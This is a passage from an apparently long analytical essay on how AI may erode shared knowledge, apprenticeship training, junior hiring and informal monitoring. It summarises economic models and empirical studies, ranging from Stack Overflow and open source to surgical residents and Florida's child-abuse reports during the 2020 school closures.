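of its old level, where v is the share of use that goes through AI and ω reflects how far cheaper development makes up for lost reward. In other words, developers could afford to lose 11%, not 70%. With the paper's preferred values, its formulas imply that the number of shared software packages falls by 70% and their average quality by about 5%. Users end up about 36% worse off, even though AI makes each package easier to use.

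The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that all of developers' reward comes from direct users. Koren and colleagues calculate that open source could keep its present scale if at least 84% of that reward came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software. They doubt that existing funding comes close, though organisations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year, mostly by letting their employees work on open-source projects. The model is therefore a better guide to small projects like Tailwind than to software that large companies maintain because they need it themselves. The 12% saving also comes from experiments with much weaker AI tools than programmers have now.

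### The knowledge-collapse model

Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Tailwind each lost something when people stopped visiting. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask whether the same process could eventually destroy a whole field's shared knowledge.

A doctor needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Working on a difficult case teaches the doctor about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. The doctor does the work to help the patient, so the addition to general knowledge is a byproduct. When AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less need to do that work and so adds less to general knowledge.

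In the model, time passes in periods, each with a new generation of identical people. Everyone has to estimate one general fact, which is the same for all, and one fact about their own case. An estimate counts as right if it is close enough to the truth. The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is high when errors are usually small. X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case:

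Y = 1/σ² + λ_I · e + τ_A.

The first term is what people know about their case before they look into it, where σ² is how much cases vary. The second is what they learn for themselves, where e is their effort and λ_I is how much each unit of effort teaches them. The third, τ_A, is the precision of the AI's advice.

Let G(X) and G(Y) be the chances of getting the general fact and the case right. The payoff is

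U = Δ_G · G(X) + Δ_X · G(X) · G(Y) − e^α / α.

Δ_G is the value of getting the general fact right, and Δ_X is the extra value of also getting the case right. The two add up to 1. The last term is the cost of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that cost rises. Getting only the case right earns no reward, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice about a case is useless without the general knowledge to apply it.

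People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

Δ_X · G(X) · λ_I · g(Y) = e^(α−1).

Here g(Y) is how much a little more precision improves the chance of getting the case right. It shrinks as Y grows, so better AI advice reduces effort. Greater general knowledge increases effort, because understanding a case is worth more to someone who can act on it. The benefit to other people doesn't appear in the equation because no one takes it into account.

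The stock of general knowledge then changes from one generation to the next:

1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G · I · e) + Σ².

*I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ_G is how much each unit of their effort adds to shared knowledge. Σ² is how much the world changes between generations. A new disease or a new version of a programming language makes some old knowledge obsolete, so a community that stops learning gradually has less useful knowledge.

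### When better advice makes people worse off

In the model, general knowledge disappears completely only under certain conditions. One is that the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is above 4, meaning that a 1% change in the reward for a little more effort changes effort by more than 4%.

When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to replace obsolete knowledge is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity. The threshold is therefore ε = 4. Above it, chosen effort falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, so a small stock keeps shrinking until nothing is left.

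The outcome then depends on how accurate the AI is. Below a critical level of accuracy, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, and one that starts with too little loses all of it. The more accurate the AI, the more knowledge a community needs at the start to avoid this loss. Above the critical level, every community loses all its general knowledge, and the change is abrupt.

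People can lose from better AI even without a collapse. The table shows where the model settles for one set of illustrative values, with an elasticity of only 1. (The others are Δ_X = 1, Δ_G = 0, σ² = 1, λ_I = 1, λ_G · I = 20 and Σ² = 0.2.)

| Precision of AI advice, τ_A | Effort | General fact right | Case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.18 | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 86% | 85% | 73% |
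| 3 | 0.02 | 73% | 96% | 70% |
| 6 | 0.002 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Moderately good advice raises the success rate from 66% to 73%. Nearly perfect advice lowers it to 50%, because people know almost everything about their own case and too little about the field. The effect of slightly better AI on the long-run payoff is

Δ_X · G(X) · g(Y) − (resulting fall in G(X)) · (Δ_G + Δ_X · G(Y)).

The first part is the gain from better advice, which becomes small once the advice is good. The second is the loss of general knowledge, which does more damage as that knowledge gets scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the payoff rises with accuracy up to a point, then falls.

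People in each generation are better off using the AI, given the general knowledge they inherited, but their use of it harms later generations. This is why the authors consider deliberately making AI advice less precise, which Kallel and El Louadi think is politically infeasible.

### Why better pooling helps

Raising I, the number of people who share what they learn, increases general knowledge without doing anyone's own work for them. It also makes people work harder, because their effort is worth more when combined with more general knowledge. In the model, better pooling therefore always raises the long-run payoff. Ten times as much pooling would raise the success rate in the last row of the table from 50% to 78%.

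More pooling helps prevent a collapse, but with diminishing returns. In large communities, the AI accuracy that triggers a collapse rises only with the logarithm of I, the measure of pooling, so each tenfold increase in pooling raises that threshold by the same small amount.

The result also assumes that people contribute what they have found out for themselves. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI that learns from people's beliefs and passes a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems that pool knowledge on a single topic or from a single area do better. Stack Overflow, with its separate communities for different subjects, was closer to that than a general chatbot is.

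### How strongly does effort respond?

With an elasticity of 4, which is very high, halving the reward for effort would cut effort by 94%. Kallel and El Louadi note that the model's elasticity was not estimated, and nobody knows which fields, if any, come close to 4.

Stack Overflow's decline alone doesn't show such an extreme response, because we would also need to know how much the reward for posting fell. If chatbots removed 90% of the reward for posting a question, even an elasticity of 1 would produce a 90% drop. Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how effort responds to the accuracy of AI, which would be useful, but that isn't the quantity that has to exceed 4.

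The threshold depends on how sharply public contributions fall when private effort falls. If halving effort cuts contributions by three quarters instead of half, as an extension of the model allows, the threshold falls to 2. Contributions could easily fall this sharply on a site where people post only after trying everything else.

Effort probably responds less to AI in professions with compulsory training. Acemoglu and colleagues mention medicine, where minimum years of study guarantee some learning whatever AI can do. A complete collapse of shared knowledge therefore seems more likely where people contribute voluntarily. The model leaves out the possibility that people use the time AI saves them to produce other public knowledge, such as a new open-source package.

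### Would experts keep knowledge alive?

Everyone in the model is the same and lives for one period, so no one learns general principles early in a career and benefits from them for decades. No one has the job of maintaining shared knowledge, either. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that real communities have people who do that job. The title refers to the theory that humans evolved to live long past childbearing age because grandmothers helped provide for the young. Older experts play a similar role when they write textbooks and correct other people's mistakes, and they still have reasons to do so when AI gives advice about individual cases.

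Robbins is right that, mathematically, general knowledge can't fall to zero if even a few people contribute regardless of what AI can do. But it could still fall very low. Stack Overflow's most experienced users were the closest it had to such people, and they cut back on answering when its audience shrank. University researchers and other experts paid to maintain knowledge are probably more dependable than volunteers who work for recognition.

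### AI that makes discoveries

In the basic model, AI gives advice about individual cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this in an extension, where AI contributes a fixed amount of new public information, τ_syn, in each period:

1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G · I · e + τ_syn) + Σ².

General knowledge then never falls to zero. Better advice still discourages human effort, but a modest contribution from AI can more than make up for the loss. In the example above, if AI supplied 14% as much public information as people did before AI existed, the success rate in the last row would rise from 50% to 76%, compared with 66% without AI.

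Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can already create real novelty in fields where a computer can check the results. Their examples include AlphaGo Zero, which improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, and systems that prove theorems with the help of proof-checking software. They also cite Fawzi and colleagues, who in 2022 used AI to find faster ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers).

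These examples are evidence that AI can produce general knowledge, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so AI can try many ideas and find out which are right without anyone's help. Programming is partly similar, because an AI agent can run the code and see whether the error has gone. Medicine is much less similar, because learning that a drug harms a particular group of patients requires someone to treat them, notice the harm and record it.

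A discovery also has to become public. A company has good reason to publish the proof of a famous theorem, because it brings attention, but much less reason to publish the fix for an obscure software error. The economist Fetzer argues in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* that markets already reward private predictions far more than checking and sharing knowledge. A coding agent could easily post every new fix on a public site, which might become more complete than Stack Overflow ever was. But the programmer who asked for help has little reason to share the fix once their website works, and the AI company has a reason not to, because it would be giving its competitors free training data.

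## Who trains the next experts when AI does the junior work?

Skilled workers can't fully write down some of what they know, so it never reaches a site like Stack Overflow. A junior investment banker can learn from a manual how to fill in a financial model. It takes longer to learn which model suits a deal, or how to spot a figure that looks odd even though it passed every check. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, uses banking to illustrate such tacit knowledge, and law and medicine are similar.

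Juniors pick up this kind of judgment through routine work, much of which AI can now do. Young people's employment has weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI, though researchers disagree about how much of that is due to AI. There is far less evidence on the separate question of whether the next generation will be less skilled.

### The apprentice's bargain

A novice usually has no money to pay an expert for training. Banks are reluctant to lend it because they can't repossess a skill, and a promise to pay the expert later is weak because the novice can leave once trained. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) shows how the expert and novice can still make a deal. The expert first teaches a little for free. The novice then stays to learn more, and in exchange gives the expert what that knowledge produces.

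In the published version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, derive a "1/e rule" for how much the expert teaches at the start. A simplified version shows where it comes from. Let Y be the yearly output of a fully trained worker, y(t) the novice's output after t years, T the length of the training and r the rate at which both people discount the future. The novice stays only if finishing the training is worth at least as much as leaving now:

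e^(−r(T − t)) · Y/r ≥ y(t)/r.

The expert wants the novice to produce as much as possible in the meantime, so teaches right up to this limit. That gives y(t) = Y · e^(−r(T − t)). The expert keeps all of this output during the training, and its value at the start is

∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) · y(t) dt = Y · T · e^(−rT).

The expert gains the most when training lasts T = 1/r years, where r is the annual discount rate. That is ten years at a rate of 10% and twenty at 5%. The novice therefore starts with enough knowledge to produce y(0) = Y/e, about 37% of full output, and earns the rest of the knowledge through work. In the model, the expert could teach everything on the first day and stretches out the training only to get more work from the novice. Real skills take time to learn, so the model surely exaggerates how much of an apprenticeship is delay.

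The bargain often looks harsh. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) finds that the most profitable arrangement for the employer has apprentices work inefficiently hard for little or no pay. Ide points to junior investment bankers, who routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week.

Gary Becker argued that a firm won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that the bargain solves this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so it recovers the cost of training before the associate leaves.

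### What AI does to the bargain

If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less useful work to offer in exchange for training. *Training in the Age of AI*, a 2025 working paper by Garicano and Rayo, adds AI to their earlier model. AI does the simplest tasks almost for free, so a novice is useful only once they know enough to outperform it. The effect on training depends on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who has just passed that point. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

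The 1/e rule explains why the threshold is e. The expert's free lessons bring the novice up to Y/e. If AI's output, A, is lower than that, the novice is better than AI from the start and the training goes ahead as before. If A is higher, the novice has to start at A, and the expert has less knowledge left to sell. In the simplified version above, the training then lasts ln(Y/A)/r years. With a discount rate of 10%, that is 6.9 years if a trained worker produces twice as much as AI alone, and only 1.8 years if they produce 1.2 times as much. A shorter apprenticeship gives the firm less time to recover its costs, and if it becomes too short, the firm stops hiring novices.

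AI can also make the trained worker more productive, which pushes the ratio back up. Suppose AI alone does legal work worth $100,000 a year, and a trained lawyer using AI does work worth $300,000. The ratio is 3, so training is safe. If AI alone improves to $150,000, the lawyer's output has to reach about $408,000 to keep training safe. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the two effects. Rayo suggests that universities could help by teaching general principles, so that graduates start out above the level of AI. That seems sensible for knowledge that a lecture can convey, but classrooms are worst at teaching tacit knowledge.

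The public benefit of training builds up over generations. A trained lawyer who moves to another firm or a government office teaches juniors there, who later teach others, and the firm that first trained the lawyer can't charge any of them.

### A ten-minute walk

Even in firms that value mentoring, it can depend on something as minor as where people sit. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer. Colleagues had to review each engineer's code before it went live, and their comments could be perfunctory or instructive. The firm encouraged good feedback but didn't reward extensive comments, because people could have earned the reward with superficial ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same problem in rewarding a home contractor for care over detail.

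Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about a ten-minute walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home, so the difference stopped mattering.

| | Extra comments for engineers whose whole team sat together |
|---|---|
| Offices open | 23.9% |
| Offices closed | 7.1% |
| Difference | 16.8 points |

Allowing for lasting differences between engineers raises the estimate to 18.3%, or about one and a half comments on each piece of code. Comments from people outside the team did not change. If the teams that sat together had been doing work that needed more feedback, outsiders' comments should have followed the same pattern, so this is convincing evidence that sitting together mattered.

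Working in buildings a walk apart reduced feedback as much as working in different states did. Feedback between teammates who still sat together also fell by 14.5% when even one colleague was in the other building, apparently because the team moved its daily meeting to video so that colleague could join. Nobody intended these arrangements to affect training. New hires and young engineers lost the most feedback, and there was no detectable effect on engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm.

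The lost comments seem to have been useful. While everyone was working from home, engineers who had previously sat with their whole team were about three percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those who hadn't. This comparison is weaker than the one for feedback because data on code quality are missing for the years before the offices closed. But the advantage was larger for engineers who had spent more months on such a team.

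Senior engineers did this teaching, and those who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main code-base than those who didn't. Most of that gap closed when they began working from home. One of these engineers, who had suspected that working from home felt productive because it involved less mentoring, called the findings "a punch in the gut". A firm that measured only output would have seen the improvement but not the loss of mentoring.

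The retailer did not keep all the benefit of its training either. During the closures, 1.2% of the engineers from teams that had sat together left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. By the end, other firms had hired away almost a quarter of the first group and a sixth of the second. The retailer paid both groups about the same, so it was not rewarding the extra skill that its rivals could apparently see.

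The study examined distance, not AI, but it suggests how AI might weaken mentoring in firms that still hire juniors. About half of the effect of sitting together came from follow-up exchanges, in which an engineer asked a reviewer to explain a comment. An engineer who can ask a chatbot has less need to ask the reviewer. Senior engineers would gain time, as they did when they worked from home, but they and the juniors might not notice that some teaching had stopped.

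While its offices were closed, the retailer also hired older engineers. Fewer than a third of its new engineers were under 29, compared with more than half before and after the closure. In effect, it relied on skills that other firms had paid to develop. That works for one firm, but if every firm does it, the supply of experienced people eventually runs out.

### Surgeons with less to do

Hospitals train surgeons deliberately, but trainees still get most of their practice in operations that need an assistant. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, residents (doctors training as surgeons) learned by helping and gradually taking on more of the operation. With a surgical robot, one surgeon controls the instruments from a console and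 needs much less help, so the resident mostly watches.

Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" this way. Approved training stopped working for most of them. Some became competent through what Beane calls shadow learning, which means breaking or bending training rules out of sight of the people who made them. Beane writes in an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership that hospitals and other employers tolerate these practices because of the results. That makes the problem harder to see, since a hospital still produces some good robotic surgeons and can assume its training programme is responsible.

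These surgical robots were not AI, and the surgeon still controlled every movement. Residents lost practice because the senior surgeon no longer needed their help, and junior lawyers lose it the same way when AI drafts a contract. Surgery's regulators and teaching hospitals already accept responsibility for training, so they can require practice that operations no longer provide. In most office work, no one has that duty towards junior staff such as analysts.

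### Ide's model

Ide's model, unlike the apprentice's bargain, accounts for whom novices learn from. In the model, automation can slow the spread of skill even if every novice still has a job.

People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, q. Producing anything requires one expert and N routine tasks. Machines can do I of those tasks, and novices have to do the rest, so each expert who is working employs N − I novices. The expert's output is

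q · m^I · h^(N − I),

where m is the productivity of a machine and h is that of a novice. Machines are better at the tasks they can do, so m is greater than h.

A novice learns everything their expert knows and becomes an equally skilled expert in the next period. Novices therefore accept lower pay to work for the best experts. Since each expert needs more than one novice and the two generations are the same size, there aren't enough novices for every expert. The least skilled experts can't afford any, so they produce nothing and pass their knowledge on to no one. The best experts each train several successors, so average skill rises from one generation to the next.

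How fast it rises depends on the number of novices per expert and on how far the best experts are ahead of the rest, which Ide measures with a number θ between 0 and 1. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of

(N − I)^θ.

In one of Ide's numerical examples, N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. Each working expert then trains 1.7 novices, 59% of experts have work, and output grows by 30% per period. The discount rate suggests that a period is about ten years, so output grows by 2.7% a year.

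Now suppose that machines become able to do a further Δ = 0.5 of the tasks, and that they are twice as productive as novices. Each expert now needs only 1.2 novices. The best experts let some of theirs go, and these novices find work with less skilled experts who previously had none. No novice is unemployed, and 83% of experts now have work. Let s be the new number of novices per expert divided by the old one, which is 1.2/1.7 = 0.71. After t periods, output with the new machines divided by output without them is

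(m/h)^Δ · s^(−(1 − θ)) · s^(θt) = 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^t.

The factor of 1.41 is the gain from replacing novices with better machines, and the factor of 1.19 is the gain from the extra experts who can now produce something. The remaining factor is the loss from fewer novices learning from the best experts. This loss compounds because the next generation is less skilled than it would have been, and so passes on less to the one after it.

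| Periods after automation | Output without it | Output with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 170 | 202 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 222 | 221 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 | 0.84 |

Automation raises output by 68% at once but slows its growth from 2.7% a year to 0.9%, so after about thirty years output is no higher than it would have been without automation. During the first two decades, people would see only an economy that was richer than before, with the same number of entry-level jobs.

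### When automation lowers welfare

Whether this trade is worth making depends on how much weight future income gets, and at least in this example, a small change in that weight reverses the answer. Ide defines welfare as the sum of everyone's income, present and future, with future income discounted. When each year counts 4% less than the one before, automation lowers welfare by about 17.5%, before counting the cost of the extra machines. If each year counted about 5% less, automation would raise welfare slightly.

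Ide proves that there is always such a threshold. Experts may still choose automation when it does more harm than good, because novices can't always pay to prevent it. Suppose a machine would earn a top lawyer $60,000 more than an unpaid junior would, and the job would add $100,000 to the junior's later income. The junior would be willing to pay $60,000 to keep the job, but novices have nothing to offer except their work, and this one already works for free. The lawyer buys the machine, and $40,000 of value is lost. This problem doesn't arise with less sought-after experts, because their juniors still earn a wage and can accept a lower one.

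In several of Ide's own extensions, automation can leave learning unharmed or even improve it. Machines may save the expert's time as well as the novice's. If an expert needs only 1.2 novices per project but can now run one and a half projects, they train 1.8 novices instead of 1.7, and knowledge spreads faster. Technology that creates new tasks for novices has a similar effect. Automating tasks that teach nothing doesn't harm learning, and those tasks probably include much of what juniors complain about. An expert with fewer novices may also teach each of them better.

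The size of the loss also depends on the basic model's strong assumption that the economy grows only because novices copy the best experts. In the model, nobody improves on their teacher or invents anything, so slower copying reduces growth one for one. In reality, research and new equipment would keep some growth going. The thirty years in the example are best read as an illustration of how long such a loss could stay hidden.

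There is almost no direct evidence that AI is moving juniors to worse mentors. Ide cites press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. There is better evidence that a first job affects a person's later career. Economists who finish their doctorates in a weak job market start at lower-ranked institutions and publish less for years afterwards, and young Spanish workers whose first employer is large go on to earn more. These findings support the idea that juniors learn from the people around them, but large employers offer other advantages besides good mentors, so the findings don't isolate the effect of mentors, which Ide's model depends on.

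### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed data on junior employment come from ADP, a US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms and ranked their occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Young workers in exposed jobs were therefore at

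0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

of the level they would have reached by keeping pace with the rest, a gap of 19%. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment as a whole has not collapsed.

Firms mostly reduced the number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI by hiring fewer of them. Young workers in these jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them than other young workers. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mainly use it to help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI is replacing the routine work that used to justify a junior's salary.

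Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge several reasons to be careful with the 19% in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They call their figures descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

The gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed is 18%, but it halves to 9% after accounting for the share of workers with degrees. The data don't show which figure is right. The smaller one is right if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the larger one is right if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach.

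Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some of the later decline only reversed that boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the fall from the peak was about 30 percentage points, of which 13 returned exposed jobs to their 2018 and 2019 level and 17 took them below it. The gap was still widening in 2026.

A more serious doubt is whether ADP's clients are typical. From 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind those in the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In a large Census Bureau survey covering the same years, the gap was 2 points and could easily have been zero. The national effect in those years was therefore probably much smaller than the payroll data imply. The survey does not yet show what happened after 2024, when much of the gap's growth took place.

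Remote work is a rival explanation. Emanuel and colleagues find that unemployment rose among young graduates in jobs that people can do from home, but not in other jobs. They estimate that remote work explains 64% of the overall rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, and argue that firms don't want beginners whom nobody can train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that accounting for remote work reduces the employment gap they find only from 18% to 15%. Both may be right, because the first study covers unemployment up to 2024 and the second covers employment up to mid-2026. Remote work may well explain more of the early decline and AI more of the recent one. If so, both have reduced young people's access to mentors.

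Other studies have reached mixed conclusions. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young workers in the US and UK. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Ide cites Danish research which found that chatbots spread widely and changed what people did at work but had little measurable effect on earnings. Together, these findings make it likely that AI has reduced junior hiring in some US occupations, though possibly by much less than 19%.

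Employment figures are a useful warning, but they don't measure how much people are learning. An occupation with a fifth fewer 22-year-olds won't necessarily have a fifth fewer experts in 2045, because many juniors would have left the field anyway and some people will enter it later. Those who do get hired may also have more of a senior's attention. In Ide's model, however, skill can decline even when junior employment stays the same.

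### Are people who use AI losing skill?

Much less research has measured skill itself, and it covers two different problems: experts getting worse at something they could already do, and beginners failing to learn it.

The best-known evidence on experts comes from a study of colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish medical centres who look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of patients examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

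The study can't establish how much of the drop AI caused, though a fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if AI caused all of it. Patients weren't assigned to AI at random, so doctors may have used it for the people most likely to have growths, leaving healthier patients in the other group. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors miss more growths. There was no comparison group of centres without AI, so this is a simple before-and-after comparison of the kind that would have misled anyone studying the Rocky Mountain News. The study also doesn't show how long any loss of skill lasts. The finding is a good reason to run a better study, which hospitals could do fairly easily by choosing at random which examinations use AI.

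A small experiment at Anthropic gives stronger evidence on learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The largest difference was in finding errors in code, a skill people especially need if their job is to check AI's work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could have been due to chance.

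People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. But they chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with. The experiment also measured what people remembered just after a single short session, so we can infer little from it about a junior who spends two years working with AI and has to deal with the consequences when something breaks.

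Some skills are more worth keeping than others. A programmer who forgets how to use a particular library loses little if AI can use it reliably. The loss matters when AI fails, when someone has to judge its work, or when the forgotten skill was a step towards a more valuable one. Ide's banker learns to spot a strange figure partly by filling in hundreds of ordinary ones. Judgment plausibly depends on such routine practice, but nobody has shown how much practice it takes, or whether reviewing AI's work would do just as well.

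### AI as a mentor

AI may also be able to teach what experts know. Ide mentions *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during customer conversations. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies tended to solve the problem, so in effect it passed on the habits of the best agents. Agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents gained about twice that, while the most experienced gained very little in speed.

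Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived. The Anthropic experiment found the opposite, probably because programmers could let the assistant do the whole task, while support agents had to read each suggestion, decide whether it fitted and use it in a live conversation.

An AI mentor would remove the main obstacle in Ide's model, which is that teaching takes an expert's own time. Each expert can teach only one or two novices, so most novices learn from someone who is good but not the best. If software can pass on what the best expert knows, every novice can learn it. Mentoring would also no longer depend on who sits near whom, and the programmers who hesitated to ask a busy colleague could ask as often as they liked. For juniors at firms with poor mentors or none,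 this could easily outweigh everything they lose.

The effects are less clear once the experts the AI learned from have retired. Their old conversations remain, so their knowledge is not lost at once. But if the company launches a new product, customers will have problems that no agent has seen before, and someone will have to find the first good answers. Previously the best agents did this, and the assistant learned from them. If everyone now follows the assistant's suggestions and the company no longer develops exceptional agents, new conversations will mostly repeat the assistant's existing answers. This resembles the knowledge-collapse model, in which good advice about individual cases reduces the effort that produces general knowledge.

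Customer support may avoid this problem because the company finds out within minutes whether a reply worked. An AI system could try different answers and learn from the results without an expert to imitate, much as AI can improve at mathematics by checking its own proofs. A contract's weaknesses, by contrast, may appear only in a dispute ten years later, and most contracts are never disputed. A lawyer who has seen a few such disputes knows which clauses cause trouble, but an AI trained only on the contracts would have little way to learn this. In work like this, AI will probably depend on human experts for longer, and the firms using it will have the least immediate reason to train them.

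## What do workers notice that nobody pays them to notice?

Working near other people lets workers notice when someone is in trouble. A bank teller may know that an elderly customer withdraws $200 every Friday. If she asks for $9,000 one week while a man she calls her nephew waits by the door, the teller may suspect fraud. This informal monitoring stops when the customer starts banking through an app.

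The idea goes back to Jane Jacobs, a New York writer on cities. In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), she argued that shopkeepers, residents and passers-by who have their own reasons to be on a street do more than the police to keep it safe. Her evidence for these "eyes on the street" was largely anecdotal. In one story, shopkeepers came out one after another to watch a man who was trying to make a small girl go with him, though he turned out to be her father.

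Informal monitoring only works if a worker sees the same people regularly, learns what is normal for them, notices a change and knows whom to tell. Even workers with a legal duty to report may not know the procedure. Education Week (1989) described a survey of US school districts in which 95% of superintendents said their district had a written procedure for reporting suspected child abuse, but only 57% of teachers in the same districts said their schools had one.

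In simplified form,

share of problems caught = share of people the worker still sees × chance of noticing × chance of reporting.

Suppose tellers see every elderly fraud victim, notice 20% of the cases and report half of those, so they catch 10%. If training doubles both rates, they catch 40%. If four-fifths of the victims then switch to an app and no longer see a teller, the trained tellers catch only 8% of all cases, fewer than before the training.

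### Florida's missing reports

The best-measured case is the closure of US schools in 2020. Lessons moved online, still taught by teachers rather than software, so much of the paid work continued while daily contact with students stopped. Every state requires teachers to report suspected abuse or neglect, though schools hire them to teach. School staff made 21.1% of all reports in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. In California, they account for 16% of confirmed reports during the school year and under 2% in summer, according to PPIC, a research institute there.

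Florida closed its schools on 16 March 2020. Baron, Goldstein and Wallace (2020), in *Suffering in silence*, wanted to know how many allegations the state's child abuse hotline would otherwise have received. They had no comparison group, because schools in nearby states closed at about the same time. Instead they predicted the number from the hotline's own history:

allegations = usual level for that calendar month + level for that year + long-run trend.

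Baron and colleagues estimated the three parts from monthly data for 2004 to 2019. The prediction was close in January and February 2020, two months they hadn't used to build it. The hotline then received about 4,200 fewer allegations than predicted in March and 10,700 fewer in April. Together, that was about 15,000, or 27%, below the prediction. They also tested each of the 192 months before 2020 in turn, as if the closures had happened then. Hardly any of these imaginary closures showed as large a drop, so chance is a poor explanation for the real one.

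It is harder to tell how much of the drop came from schools, because children also stopped seeing doctors, relatives and neighbours. Baron and colleagues point out that allegations fell by 6,033 from March to April, close to the usual fall of 5,956 from May to June, when the summer break starts. But March was already unusually low, and April's shortfall against the prediction was nearly twice the usual summer fall. This suggests that schools explain somewhat more than half of the shortfall.

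Another of their arguments is weaker than it looks. School staff make most "initial" allegations (the first about a particular case). Initial allegations account for 85% of the drop, but they were already 84% of all allegations, so they fell by about the same proportion as the rest. Allegations also rose by 12% in May while schools stayed closed. Child Welfare Monitor's *Did child maltreatment fall under COVID-19?* reports that referrals to child protection agencies were 19% lower from July to September 2020 than a year earlier, even though most schools are closed for much of that period every year.

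Better evidence that schools matter comes from before the pandemic. In *Beyond Reading, Writing, and Arithmetic*, Benson, Fitzpatrick and Bondurant (2025) used 14 years of US records to study two sudden changes in children's contact with schools. The first is the start and end of summer break, and the second is the birthday cutoff for starting school, which keeps some children at home a year longer than others of almost the same age. Both methods show that educators report cases that would otherwise go unreported. Baron and colleagues cite an earlier version, which found 30% to 65% more cases at the beginning and end of the school year than at the beginning and end of summer break.

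In the Florida data, allegations fell 8 percentage points more in counties with more school nurses per pupil, and 13 points more in counties with more school psychologists per pupil. The number of teachers per pupil made no difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because counties that hire more psychologists may differ in other ways. Specialists may do much of the detecting, or a worried teacher may be more likely to act when there is a nurse to ask. Either way, some of this monitoring is closer to a paid job than the usual picture of an observant teacher implies.

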